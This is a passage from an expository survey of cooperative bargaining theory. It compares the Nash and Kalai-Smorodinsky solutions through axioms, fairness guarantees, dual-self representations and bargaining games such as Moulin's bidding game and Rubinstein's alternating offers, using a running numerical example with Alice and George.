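With three players, both can matter. Suppose there are three experts, one for each pair of players, and each reports the smaller share in their pair. The planner picks the highest report, which comes from the expert who ignores the player with the smallest share, so the score is the middle share of the three. In the problem with Alice, George and Clara, the planner chooses option A or option C outright, instead of tossing a coin between them as under the maxmin rule. Under A, Alice and Clara get the most they could have hoped for and George gets nothing.

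### The same formula with gains

Weak independence and scale invariance suit an arbitrator who wants the agreement to reflect bargaining power. Nakamura points out that they don't suit an arbitrator who already has a measure of social welfare and wants to maximize it. Removing options should not change how she ranks the rest, and she has no reason to ignore the units in which she measures gains.

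For this case he proves a companion theorem that replaces weak independence with the full independence axiom, and scale invariance with homogeneity. Homogeneity requires only that multiplying everyone's gains by the same number leave the choice unchanged. The formula is the same except that it uses gains instead of shares, so it no longer includes the ideal point.

| Experts | With shares | With gains |
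|---|---|---|
| One, with every list | Kalai-Smorodinsky: (16.2, 37.7) | Equal gains: (22.5, 22.5) |
| One, with equal weights | Nash: (17.5, 35) | Nash: (17.5, 35) |
| One for each list, with the multipliers above | Largest sum of shares: (20, 30) | Largest total gain: (0, 70) |

Nash's rule is the only one in both classes, because no other rule combines full independence with scale invariance and the remaining axioms. The two classes have different purely pessimistic rules, so pessimism alone doesn't lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. We also need a reason to measure gains in shares, the same reason a defender of the maxmin reading has to give.

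### Whether the selves explain anything

In the theory of individual choice, the selves have some empirical content. Chandrasekher and colleagues show that a person who is averse to uncertainty when comparing any two bets, but not when comparing ten, must have belief sets that overlap in pairs but not always in tens. An experimenter could look for this pattern of choices. They also show that, when the sets are described in a standard way, one person is more averse to uncertainty than another exactly when the two have the same utilities and the first person's Optimism has fewer options.

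But the same preferences usually fit several descriptions of the selves, as they do for Nash's rule. Suppose one expert considers every list that gives Alice at least half the weight, and another considers every list that gives George at least half. For shares of (0.9, 0.4), the first reports 0.6 and the second 0.4, and the optimistic planner takes 0.6. This is Nash's score, and the same procedure gives Nash's score for every other pair of shares. So we can describe Nash's rule either as a single expert with no choice to make or as an optimistic planner choosing between the reports of two pessimistic experts. An arbitrator would make the same choices under both descriptions, so we can't learn from those choices which one is true.

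Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that Pessimism can always move first instead, although the collection of sets may have to change. The sets can stay the same for the rule that scores three players by their middle share. Each expert now reports the larger share in a pair, and a pessimistic planner takes the lowest report, which is again the middle share. Chandrasekher and colleagues also offer a reading with only one self, who chooses how cautious to be from a limited range of attitudes.

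The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule doesn't have this freedom when each expert is a set of weights. Suppose some expert gave Alice at most a weight m below 1. If an agreement gave George a full share and Alice a small share s, this expert's score would be at least s^m, which is larger than s. The planner's score would then be above the smallest share, but the rule requires them to be equal. Every expert must therefore include the list that gives Alice all the weight and, by the same argument, the one that gives George all the weight. Because the sets are convex, every expert must also include every list in between. All the experts are then identical, so the rule is purely pessimistic in every representation of this kind.

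The pessimistic self adds nothing to the instruction to maximize the smallest share, and the reason for guarding against the worst belief doesn't apply to weights. A person guards against the worst belief about an urn because their own belief can turn out to be wrong. No future event will reveal that Alice's weight was really 1, so the arbitrator needs a moral or practical reason to guard against that weighting, such as concern for the worst-off player or fear that one player will refuse.

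The dual-self reading is more useful for the wider family. It shows that an arbitrator who kept the first five axioms but rejected combination improvement could end up judging each agreement by whichever standard makes it look best. The rule that leaves George with nothing does this, and few people would want an arbitrator to reason that way.

### Requiring the weightings to agree

The unanimity rule from the last section also uses several weightings, but it leaves two agreements unranked when the weightings order them differently. Under the weightings (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3), shares of (0.9, 0.4) score about 0.57 and 0.73, while (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.6 under both. Neither agreement scores higher under both weightings, so the arbitrator selects both. If (0.65, 0.65) becomes available, it beats (0.6, 0.6) under both weightings but beats (0.9, 0.4) only under the first, so she selects (0.9,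 0.4) and (0.65, 0.65).

This rule, one of the coarse Nash solutions of Nakada and Nakamura, violates the full independence axiom for rules that select several agreements. If we remove (0.65, 0.65) again, (0.9, 0.4) is still available and was among her choices, so the axiom would not let (0.6, 0.6) return. Nakada and Nakamura think that it should return, since nothing available beats it any longer. They put two weaker requirements in the axiom's place:

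- If an agreement is available in two problems, the rule selects it from both exactly when it selects it from the problem that combines them.
- If we add agreements and the rule selects none of the new ones, everything it selected before stays selected.

They show that these requirements, together with efficiency, scale invariance and continuity, characterize the coarse Nash solutions. Each such solution specifies which moves from one agreement to another count as improvements, based only on the proportional change in each player's gain. A move that benefits everyone must count, a move that benefits nobody must not, and two improvements in a row must together be an improvement. A further technical condition is that very small changes to an improvement leave it an improvement.

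The list doesn't have to come from a set of weights. An arbitrator could say that one agreement beats another only if it is better for everyone or raises the product of gains by more than 1%. For Alice and George, the Nash agreement has a product of 612.5 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement about 609, only 0.6% lower. This arbitrator would accept either, but would reject option B, whose product is 600.

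If a coarse Nash solution treats the players alike, Nash's agreement is always among its choices. Suppose a move counted as an improvement when it multiplied Alice's gain by 1.5 and George's by 0.6, which lowers the product of their gains by 10%. By symmetry, multiplying hers by 0.6 and his by 1.5 would also be an improvement. Making both moves would then have to be an improvement, but it would leave each player with 90% of their original gain. So a move can count as an improvement only if it raises the product, and no move away from Nash's agreement does. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not choose (17.5, 35), Nash's agreement for Alice and George, so it cannot be a coarse Nash solution, although its agreement may be among the choices of one.

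Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, require agreement between the selves instead of between the weightings. In their theory, a person prefers one bet to another only if both its worst-case and its best-case expected utility are higher. They contrast this with the game in dual-self expected utility, where Optimism moves first and Pessimism responds. If we applied their idea to shares and allowed every list of weights, one agreement would beat another only if both its smallest and its largest share were higher. Shares of (0.65, 0.65) would beat (0.6, 0.6), but neither would be comparable with (0.9, 0.4).

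### Selves who bargain with each other

Some economists use "dual self" for a different idea, in which one person wants conflicting things and the two selves bargain to reach a compromise. In Nakamura's theory, the players are still Alice and George, and the selves only describe how an arbitrator weighs the players' shares.

de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, use such a model to explain two well-known patterns in consumer choice. Suppose apartment A is near better schools and apartment B is closer to work, and people choose each about equally often. If we add a third apartment that is worse than B in both respects but still closer to work than A, most people now choose B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. If the third apartment is instead even closer to work than B but near worse schools, most people again choose B, which is now the middle option. This is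 the compromise effect.

In de Clippel and Eliaz's model, one self cares about the commute and the other about schools. Each self gives an apartment one point for every available apartment it likes less than that one. The person chooses the apartment whose lower score is highest. With only A and B, both have a lower score of 0. Adding either kind of third apartment raises B's lower score to 1, while A and the new apartment each have a lower score of 0. This rule already had several names in the bargaining literature, including fallback bargaining.

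This rule resembles the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in that both maximize the worst score, but it counts ranks instead of measuring shares. To compare them, suppose apartment A has utilities (2, 6) and apartment B has utilities (4, 3), with the commute listed first. Suppose also that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and there are no lotteries.

| Rule | A and B only | Add (3, 2), worse than B | Add (8, 1), more extreme than B |
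|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback bargaining | A and B | B | B |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (maxmin) | A and B | A and B | B |
| Nash | A and B | A and B | A and B |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule produces the compromise effect here because the extreme apartment doubles the largest possible gain of the self that cares about the commute. It cannot produce the attraction effect, because an apartment worse than B in both respects doesn't move the ideal point and so, under weak independence, can't break the tie between A and B. The same is true of every rule in Nakamura's main theorem, as long as the disagreement point stays fixed. If people's selves do bargain, the attraction effect is evidence that they don't use any of these rules.

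*Multiself Bargaining* (Henkel, 2021) uses Nash's solution instead. Its two selves enjoy the same things at any given moment and differ only in how they value the future. If they fail to agree, they enter a contest whose winner chooses the action, and the expected result of this contest is the disagreement point. The selves negotiate an outcome that both prefer to that result. The model produces people who are less impatient about delays further in the future and therefore change their plans as time passes.

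Choices in Henkel's model can also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though Nash's solution satisfies that axiom. The axiom holds the disagreement point fixed as options are removed. In Henkel's model, the winner of the contest chooses from the available options, so removing one that the selves would never agree on can still change the disagreement point, which is what each self gets if the negotiation fails.

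## Fairness guarantees compared with Nash's solution

The dual-self representation measures gains as shares without explaining why an arbitrator should. Another derivation of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from two rules that don't use shares, the equal-gain rule and the equal-loss rule, and requires the arbitrator to respect both.

### Minimal equity

The equal-gains rule addresses the complaint "I should gain as much as you do", and the equal-losses rule addresses "I shouldn't have to give up more than you do". For Alice and George, equal gains lead to (22.5, 22.5) and equal losses to (10, 50), so Alice does better under the first rule and George under the second. Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, proposes a compromise that he calls minimal equity, which requires that every player get at least the smaller of the payoffs that the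 two rules give them. Alice must then gain at least 10 and George at least 22.5. Nash's agreement, (17.5, 35), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement, (16.2, 37.7), both meet these minimums.

But a scale-invariant rule has to satisfy minimal equity in whatever units we use. Suppose we count George's gains in units of 7/3 dollars, so that his largest possible gain is 30, the same as Alice's. The equal-gain and equal-loss rules now choose the same agreement, which gives each player about 16.2 units, so minimal equity requires at least that much for both. Nash's agreement violates this requirement because it gives George only 15 units.

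Rachmilevitch proves that, for two players, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only scale-invariant rule that always passes. The uniqueness half of the proof generalizes what happened to Nash's agreement:

1. Measure gains in shares, so that the ideal point is (1, 1). Players with equal gains now also have equal losses, so both benchmarks are the Kalai-Smorodinsky point.
2. The rule must give each player at least that much. The point is Pareto optimal, so no other feasible agreement will do.
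3. By scale invariance, the rule chooses the same agreement in the original units.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also passes in every problem. Let T be the share of their largest possible gain that each player gets under the rule. Suppose a lottery gives the equal-loss agreement with probability T and the equal-gain agreement otherwise. The equal-loss agreement gives each player their largest possible gain minus a common amount, and the equal-gain agreement gives everyone the same amount. The lottery therefore gives each player their Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff plus or minus an amount that is the same for all. That amount can't be positive, because no feasible agreement is better for everybody than the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement. So each player's Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff is at least a weighted average of the two benchmarks, and hence at least the smaller one. For Alice and George, the lottery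 gives about (15.8, 37.3), which is 38 cents below the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement for each of them.

The theorem depends heavily on changing the units. Someone who thinks that dollars are the right measure for Alice and George has no reason to care that Nash's agreement fails when we count George's gains in units of 7/3 dollars. Rachmilevitch would reply, as he does for scale invariance in general, that the rescaled problem belongs to a different pair of people, who deserve the same guarantee in their own units. This reply makes the argument coherent, but the argument then depends mostly on accepting scale invariance as a principle of justice between groups.

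### What changes with a third player

Rachmilevitch also states that no scale-invariant rule guarantees minimal equity for three or more players, because the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule then fails in some problems. He gives no examples, and the lottery argument shows that there are none, for any number of players, as long as the equal-loss agreement exists and players can throw gains away.

Another problem is that the equal-loss agreement may not exist, as Rachmilevitch notes in a 2012 paper. When Alice, George and Clara choose between options A and C, their largest possible gains are 30, 70 and 10, and with equal losses each would fall 21 short. Clara would refuse, because she would be 11 worse off than with no agreement. The guarantee also no longer singles out one rule, because leximin gives every player at least as much as the line to the ideal point does, and so satisfies the guarantee whenever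 the line rule does.

### Adding the largest total

An arbitrator might also care about the total gain, so the 2012 paper adds the utilitarian agreement, which maximizes this total, as a benchmark.

Combining it with equal gains alone leads to Nash. For two players, Rachmilevitch reports, Nash's rule is the only continuous, scale-invariant rule that always gives each player at least the smaller of the utilitarian and equal-gain payoffs. To see why, count each of Alice's dollars as two. Nash's agreement then gives both players 35. The total is 70, the highest possible, because Alice's dollars trade for exactly two of George's along the edge from B to C. (Every agreement on that edge has the same total. Continuity lets us bend the edge slightly so that Nash's agreement alone comes out on top.)

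With three players, this pair of benchmarks does produce an impossibility. Suppose Alice, George and Clara can choose gains of (4, 3, 24), (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) or (5, 0, 35). They can also use lotteries and throw gains away.

1. Count their gains in units of 4, 3 and 24. The first agreement becomes (1, 1, 1), with a total of 3, while the other two have totals of about 2.8 and 2.7. The first agreement is now both the utilitarian and the equal-gain choice, so the rule must select it.
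2. By scale invariance, the rule must also select (4, 3, 24) in the original units.
3. In those units, the equal-gain rule gives Alice 4.5 and the utilitarian rule gives her 5. She gets only 4, so the guarantee fails.

Rachmilevitch's restricted interpersonal comparisons requirement combines all three benchmarks by giving each player at least the smallest of the utilitarian, equal-gain and equal-loss payoffs. He proves that a continuous, scale-invariant rule for two players satisfies it exactly when each player always gets at least the smaller of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs. The requirement looks weaker than this in dollars, where it guarantees George 22.5 and Alice nothing.

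Two choices of units produce this result for Alice and George. If we measure gains in shares, equal gains and equal losses both give Alice 7/13, or 16.2, and the utilitarian agreement, option B, gives her 2/3, so she must gain at least 16.2. If we count her dollars double, equal gains and the utilitarian agreement both give George 35 and equal losses give him 40, so he must gain at least 35. The rule must therefore choose an agreement between (16.2, 37.7) and (17.5, 35).

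Adding the axiom of disagreement convexity singles out Nash's end of that stretch. The axiom requires the agreement to stay the same when the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. Suppose Alice and George sign an interim deal that secures half of the gains they are heading for. Under Nash's rule, further talks still end at (17.5, 35). Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the interim deal moves the final agreement from (16.2, 37.7) to about (16.3, 37.3), because it changes the most that each player can still get. The difference here is small, but a player who expects to lose from an interim deal has a reason to block it.

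### Robustness

Rachmilevitch also uses the guarantee that each player gets at least the smaller of their Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs as an axiom, called Kalai-Smorodinsky-Nash robustness. With two players, Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies both this axiom and independence of irrelevant alternatives. If individual monotonicity replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives, the only such rule is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Neither theorem requires Pareto optimality, symmetry or scale invariance as an assumption.

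Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both give each player at least half of their largest possible gain, so a robust rule does too. In the triangle from Nash's proof, with corners (0, 0), (35, 0) and (0, 70), only (17.5, 35) gives each player at least half, so a robust rule must choose it. By independence, the rule must also choose this point from Alice and George's feasible set, as before.

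We can prove the other theorem with one change to Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof. Both rules choose (16.2, 37.7) from the smaller symmetric set in that proof, so a robust rule must choose it too. Individual monotonicity then completes the proof.

An axiom that refers to both solutions can't count as independent evidence for either. Rachmilevitch supports it by limiting how far a rule may depart from independence. In the earlier triangle, both rules choose (17.5, 35). If we remove agreements until only Alice and George's feasible set remains, independence would keep the agreement at (17.5, 35), while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves it to (16.2, 37.7). If that move is the largest departure we allow, the agreement must lie between these two points. He concedes that this standard is open to criticism because it rules out even a tiny move in the opposite direction.

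Robustness also divides a family of rules that the economist Joel Sobel introduced. Each rule in it maximizes a power mean of the shares,

(½s₁^a + ½s₂^a)^(1/a),

for some number a of at most 1. The relative utilitarian solution has a = 1, Nash's rule is the limit as a approaches 0, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the limit as a falls without bound. Rachmilevitch proves that a rule in this family is robust exactly when it guarantees each player half of their largest possible gain, which happens when a is at most 0. With a = −1, Alice and George get about (16.8, 36.3). With a = 1/2 they get about (18.8, 32.3), which leaves George below half of his 70.

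### Gains from disagreement or sacrifices from the ideal

The economist Barry Nalebuff faced the conflict between gains and sacrifices in his own company's negotiation with a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients so cheaply that a deal would save $5 million. It asked for $4 million of this, on the grounds that money mattered less to it and an uneven split would therefore give both sides similar gains in utility. Nalebuff's side replied that a company that hardly notices money can easily give it up, and asked for the $4 million instead.

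In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff proposes a fairness test called perspective invariance. We apply a set of axioms once to the players' gains over the disagreement point and once to their sacrifices from the ideal point. A fair set of axioms should lead to the same agreement both times, since otherwise each side will argue for the description that favours it.

Nash's axioms fail the test. To apply them to Alice and George's sacrifices, we start at (30, 70) and extend the line through B and C in both directions. It reaches George's maximum at (0, 70), where Alice sacrifices 30, and Alice's maximum at (30, 10), where George sacrifices 60. If we count her sacrifices in units of 30 and his in units of 60, the two players are in symmetric positions along the line, so each should sacrifice half a unit, which gives (15, 40). This agreement is feasible, so by independence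 it remains the choice when we remove the points we added. Alice therefore prefers to talk about gains, which bring her 17.5 instead of 15, and George about sacrifices, which bring him 40 instead of 35.

The proof from the Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms works whether we measure shares from the disagreement point, (0, 0), or concessions from the ideal point, (1, 1), because the set it uses is symmetric from both. Equal shares are also equal concessions, so we reach (16.2, 37.7) from either end of the line joining the two points.

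| | Counting gains | Counting sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's axioms | (17.5, 35) | (15, 40) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms | (16.2, 37.7) | (16.2, 37.7) |
| Best total of shares | (20, 30) | (20, 30) |

The relative utilitarian solution, in the last row, also passes the test, because maximizing the sum of shares minimizes the sum of sacrificed shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is therefore not the only one that passes.

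Nalebuff traces Nash's failure to the agreements that Nash's proof adds and removes. When gains are counted, the proof adds agreements that give Alice a gain of up to 35, although her maximum is 30. When sacrifices are counted, it adds agreements that would leave her worse off than disagreement. Nalebuff therefore keeps only a form of weak independence, which applies to feasible sets in which no agreement is worse than disagreement for anyone. Together with Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and a mild continuity condition, this restricts the agreement to the range between the Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions. Here that range runs from (16.2, 37.7) to (20, 30), so it includes Nash's agreement for gains but not the one for sacrifices.

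To reach the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he adds an axiom about returning favours. On the extended line, Alice can have her full 30 and still leave George 10, which is 1/7 of his maximum, without giving up anything herself. George can't give Alice anything without losing some of his own maximum. He should therefore move away from his own best agreement until the share of her maximum that Alice gains and the share of his that he gives up sum to 1/7, which happens at about (2.3, 65.4). They then meet halfway between that point and (30, 10), at (16.2, 37.7). The axiom works only because it adds Alice's share to George's, so anyone who doubts that shares are comparable will reject it.

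After Nalebuff's paper appeared in *Management Science* in 2021, *On perspective invariance in bargaining* (2026) defended Nash's rule by proposing a different version of independence, under which an extension of the rule is perspective invariant. In *Perspective-Invariant Nash Bargaining in Supply Chains*, Ahangari, Yousefi and Ghambari restate the idea as a test that compares a bargaining problem with its mirror image, in which the possible sacrifices equal the possible gains of the original. Nash's rule passes if players in the mirror image sacrifice exactly what they would have gained in the original. This extends the rule consistently, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between Alice and George, who are describing the same problem in two ways.

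The experimental evidence is also mixed. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study in which people who divided tokens of unequal value ended up closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. But in data from a 1979 study, eight of nine results were at or near equal gains.

Areas offer another way to balance the two descriptions. Deng's equal-area rule, which Anbarci and Bigelow had proposed in 1994, gives Alice and George about (16.4, 37.1). Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch (2017), in *Duality, area-considerations, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, introduce its dual, which we can read as choosing the agreement so that a line to it from the ideal point halves the area out of reach. The dual gives about (15.8, 38.3). They show that the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement always lies between those of the two rules, and they characterize the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in three ways with an axiom of area-based fairness.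 It is harder to say why areas should matter to the players, since most of the area consists of agreements nobody would choose.

### The exchange rate behind each solution

Each pair of benchmarks coincides at some exchange rate between Alice's dollars and George's, and each solution is the agreement where one such pair meets:

| Standards that coincide | One dollar for Alice counts as | Agreement |
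|---|---|---|
| Equal gains and equal losses | 2.33 of George's | Kalai-Smorodinsky: (16.2, 37.7) |
| Equal gains and largest total | 2 of George's | Nash: (17.5, 35) |
| Equal losses and largest total | 2 of George's | Nash's axioms for sacrifices: (15, 40) |

Nash's rate comes from the trade available at the agreement, where Alice must give up one dollar for George to gain two. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rate is the ratio of the players' best prospects, 70 for George and 30 for Alice. Neither rate measures how much a dollar matters to either of them. When the regulation limits George to 40, Nash's rate stays at 2, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rate drops from 2.33 to 1.33 even though neither person has changed.

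The guarantees make the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fairer only for someone who wants to address both complaints, about gains and about losses, and who accepts each bargainer's best prospects as the common measure. Nash's solution suits someone who will accept less equality for a larger total. Rachmilevitch compares this attitude to asking for a favour that is a small burden to the other side and a large help to the person asking.

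Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 example separates the two attitudes more sharply than the example of Alice and George does. Both players could gain at most 1, so if gains are measured against best prospects, the choice of units is not in dispute. In the larger set, equalizing gains and equalizing losses would both give player 2 about 0.77, compared with 0.7 under Nash's rule, so player 2 can complain on either ground. Player 1 can reply that the total gain is 1.7 under Nash's rule but would be only 1.54 under the alternative, and that player 1 would lose more than three times what player 2 would gain.

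## Bargaining procedures that lead to each solution

Player 2 in that example can take a complaint to an arbitrator. Without an arbitrator, a player can only refuse offers and make new ones, so the outcome depends on the bargaining rules. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, surveys the search for rules under which self-interested players reach a given solution.

The method is to model the negotiation as a game and find its equilibrium, a pair of plans such that neither player gains by changing only their own. When players move in turn, each plan must also be best at every later point in the game. This stops players from winning concessions with threats they would never carry out. The players are assumed to know each other's preferences.

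### Moulin's bidding game

In 1984 the economist Hervé Moulin devised a game that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Serrano gives these rules for two players:

1. Both players simultaneously bid a number from 0 to 1.
2. The higher bidder proposes an agreement. (A fixed rule breaks ties.)
3. The other player accepts or rejects it.
4. After a rejection, the player who rejected gets to make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, with a probability equal to the winning bid. Otherwise the talks end in disagreement.

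A higher bid makes a player more likely to propose, but it also makes rejection more attractive to the other player.

We can solve the game by working backwards. If George makes the final offer, he proposes option C, which gives him 70, and Alice accepts because refusing would also leave her with nothing. If Alice has won the bidding with 0.6, George can expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 from rejecting her proposal, so she must offer him 42, which leaves her 14. If George has won with 0.6, he must offer Alice 0.6 × 30 = 18, which leaves him 34.

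| Winning bid | Agreement if Alice proposes | Agreement if George proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (20.7, 28) | (12, 46) |
| 0.5 | (17.5, 35) | (15, 40) |
| 7/13 | (16.2, 37.7) | (16.2, 37.7) |
| 0.6 | (14, 42) | (18, 34) |

If the winning bid is below 7/13, both players would rather propose, so the loser should bid more. If it is above 7/13, both would rather respond, so the winner should bid less. In the only equilibrium, both bid 7/13, the winner proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement, and the other player accepts, so the lottery never takes place.

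The shares are equal because the responder's share equals the winning bid, whoever responds. In equilibrium neither player prefers one role to the other, so the proposer's share must equal the winning bid too.

Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn point out in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (2014) that a cautious player would make the same bid without predicting the other's. Suppose Alice bids 0.5. If she wins, she gets 58% of her largest possible gain and George gets 50% of his. If she loses, George has bid at least 0.5, so she gets at least 50%. Her bid therefore guarantees her 50%, the smaller of the two shares in the agreement she would propose. Any other bid also guarantees her the smaller share in the agreement she would propose with it, so to get the best guarantee, she must maximize the smaller share, as the arbitrator does.

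An arbitrator who uses the game also doesn't need to work out each player's best outcome or know anyone's utilities, although the players must know each other's.

Moulin's result covers any number of players, but it assumes that each player's favourite agreement leaves the others with nothing. This assumption holds for options A and C when only Alice and George bargain. It fails when Clara joins them, because her best agreements also give Alice or George everything they could want. Goel and Krishnaswamy left open whether any game of this kind can produce the solution without the assumption.

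They also show that we can't adapt the game to leximin simply by having players bid lists of shares and ranking the lists by leximin. A player can overstate their own share in the list, and nobody else has a reason to challenge it. In one example, the players can settle on shares of (0.6, 0.6, 0.65) although (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) is feasible. Their game for leximin instead has the players make a series of choices, each between two options.

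### Alternating offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game, the players take turns proposing an agreement until one of them accepts, with no bidding and no final offer. Both players lose from delay, either because they are impatient or because the talks may break down after a rejection. We will use the risk of breakdown and suppose that the talks continue with probability 0.9 after each rejection.

In equilibrium, each proposal gives the responder exactly what they could expect by rejecting it and making the next proposal. Alice must therefore offer George 90% of what he would propose for himself, and he must do the same for her. The only pair of Pareto optimal proposals that meets both conditions is (18.4, 33.2) from Alice and (16.6, 36.8) from George. Whoever goes first makes their proposal, and the other accepts at once.

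The product of gains comes from these two conditions. Moving from Alice's proposal to George's multiplies her gain by 0.9 and divides his by 0.9, so the product stays the same.

| Chance that talks continue | Alice's proposal | George's proposal | Product of gains at either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (19.4, 31.1) | (15.6, 38.9) | 605 |
| 0.9 | (18.4, 33.2) | (16.6, 36.8) | 611 |
| 0.99 | (17.6, 34.8) | (17.4, 35.2) | 612 |

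The two proposals lie on either side of the Nash solution, the agreement with the largest product, and converge to it as the chance of continuing approaches 1. Serrano credits this result to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986).

In both games, the responder compares an offer with a gamble. In Moulin's game, the prize is the responder's best possible agreement, so the ideal point matters. With alternating offers, the prize is the responder's own next proposal, which is close to the current offer when breakdown is unlikely. The regulation that stops George from gaining more than 40 does not change the alternating offers, because he proposes only 36.8 for himself. In Moulin's game, it lowers George's prize from 70 to 40. Both players then bid 9/13, and George gets 27.7.

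In Serrano's example, two people divide a dollar. One values every cent equally. The other values the first 50 cents the same way but each later cent less, say a fifth as much. If they alternate offers and lose little from delay, they split the dollar almost equally, as they would if both valued every cent equally. In Moulin's game, the second person gets only 37.5 cents, because the whole dollar is now worth less to that person and so makes a weaker threat.

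### Claims that players can revise

Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn obtain both solutions from a single game by changing how far players can back down. Each player first claims a gain. The players then bid for the right to propose a compromise, much as in Moulin's game. The other player can accept the compromise or insist on their own claim, at a risk of disagreement that depends on the winning bid.

If the players cannot revise their claims, the game leads to Nash's solution, by an argument that goes back to John Harsanyi. Suppose Alice claims 20, which leaves George 30, and George claims 42, which leaves Alice 14. Alice would accept a risk of disagreement of up to 1 − 14/20, or 30%, to get 20 instead of 14. George would accept a risk of up to 1 − 30/42, or about 29%, to get 42 instead of 30. Alice will accept slightly more risk, so her claim prevails.

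The claim with the larger product of gains always wins this comparison. Here the products are 600 for Alice's claim and 588 for George's. Each player can protect themselves by claiming their gain under Nash's agreement, because that agreement has the largest product of all.

If the players can revise their claims freely, they have no reason to claim less than their maximum. The rest of the game is the same as Moulin's and leads to equal shares. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn also add ultimatums to alternating offers, and assume that a proposer needs time to convince the other player that an ultimatum would be risky. The result lies between the two solutions. Their formula gives Alice and George about (16.8, 36.5).

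### Incompatible demands

Nash's own game, which he published in 1953, is simpler. Both players state their demands at the same time. They get what they demand if the demands are compatible, and otherwise they get nothing. Every Pareto optimal agreement is an equilibrium of this game, because a player who asks for more loses everything. Nash singled out his solution by making the players slightly uncertain about which demands are compatible.

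In Anbarci and Boyd's (2011) *Nash demand game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, if the players' demands are incompatible, the game continues with probability p and a coin toss decides whose demand to implement. With probability 1 − p, the players get nothing.

Suppose Alice and George are about to make compatible demands that give Alice a gain of x. If she demands 30 instead, the game continues with probability p. She then gets 30 if she wins the toss, and can still get x if George wins it, because his demand stands. Her expected gain from demanding 30 is p(30 + x)/2, so she keeps to x only if her share, x/30, is at least p/(2 − p). George's share must meet the same condition.

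When p is 0.6, each share must be at least 3/7, so every Pareto optimal agreement from (12.9, 44.3) to option B is an equilibrium. When p is 0.7, each share must be at least 7/13, and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement qualifies. When p is above 0.7, no agreement is an equilibrium.

Anbarci and Boyd call the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution the outcome of the most robust equilibrium, meaning the one that remains an equilibrium at the highest chance of continuing, p, at which any agreement is possible. Players won't necessarily choose it, because many other agreements are also equilibria when p is lower.

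Another problem, which Anbarci, Rong and Roy describe in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, is that both players may demand their maximum whatever p is, because neither can gain by demanding less. With p at 0.7, Alice and George would then expect only 10.5 and 24.5.

Their own version of the game leads to Nash's solution. The further apart the demands are, the more likely the talks are to break down. If they do, an arbiter who may favour either side implements one of the two demands. If each side is equally likely to be favoured, the outcome approaches Nash's as the chance of arbitration shrinks to zero. If p is fixed, an extreme demand is no riskier than a modest one, so a player who breaks an agreement might as well demand everything. When the risk grows with the gap between the demands, the player is tempted mainly by smaller demands.

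### The cheapest norm to enforce

Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, makes a similar comparison for social norms. A norm prescribes a division, but either player can try to take more, so Tatur asks which division a society could sustain with the weakest enforcement.

Suppose any attempt to take more fails with the same probability r, and a player whose attempt fails gets nothing. Anyone who breaks the norm will then try to take everything. Alice and George both respect the norm only if each one's share is at least 1 − r. The agreement with the largest smallest share therefore needs the lowest r, as this table shows alongside the result for Anbarci and Boyd's game:

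| Agreement | Smaller share | Highest p at which it is an equilibrium | Lowest r that sustains it as a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Option B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

If the chance of failure starts at zero and rises at least in proportion to the amount a player tries to take, Nash's solution is the easiest to sustain. Enforcement then has to deter small grabs, and a small grab tempts a player if it increases their gain by a large percentage.

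Both agreements are lotteries between options B and C. Under Nash's agreement, either player would raise their own gain by 1.14% by shifting one percentage point of probability to the option they prefer. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement, the same shift would raise George's gain by 1.06% and Alice's by 1.24%. To deter both players from attempting this shift, the chance that an attempt causes bargaining to fail must be at least about 1.14% under Nash's agreement and 1.24% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement.

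Other kinds of enforcement favour other agreements. In one of Tatur's examples, two people make a product worth $1, but either can steal it unfinished and sell it for 60 cents. An equal split needs the smallest punishment to deter theft, 10 cents, because each person gets 50 cents from the split and could get 60 by stealing.

Tatur also works out which divisions could be the easiest to sustain under some form of enforcement. Suppose two people divide a dollar, and one values money in proportion to the amount while the other values it by its square root. By Tatur's method, the second person could get from 29 to 50 cents. Nash's solution gives that person 33 cents and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 38. We cannot say which of the two to expect without knowing how a society enforces its norms.

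### Laboratory evidence

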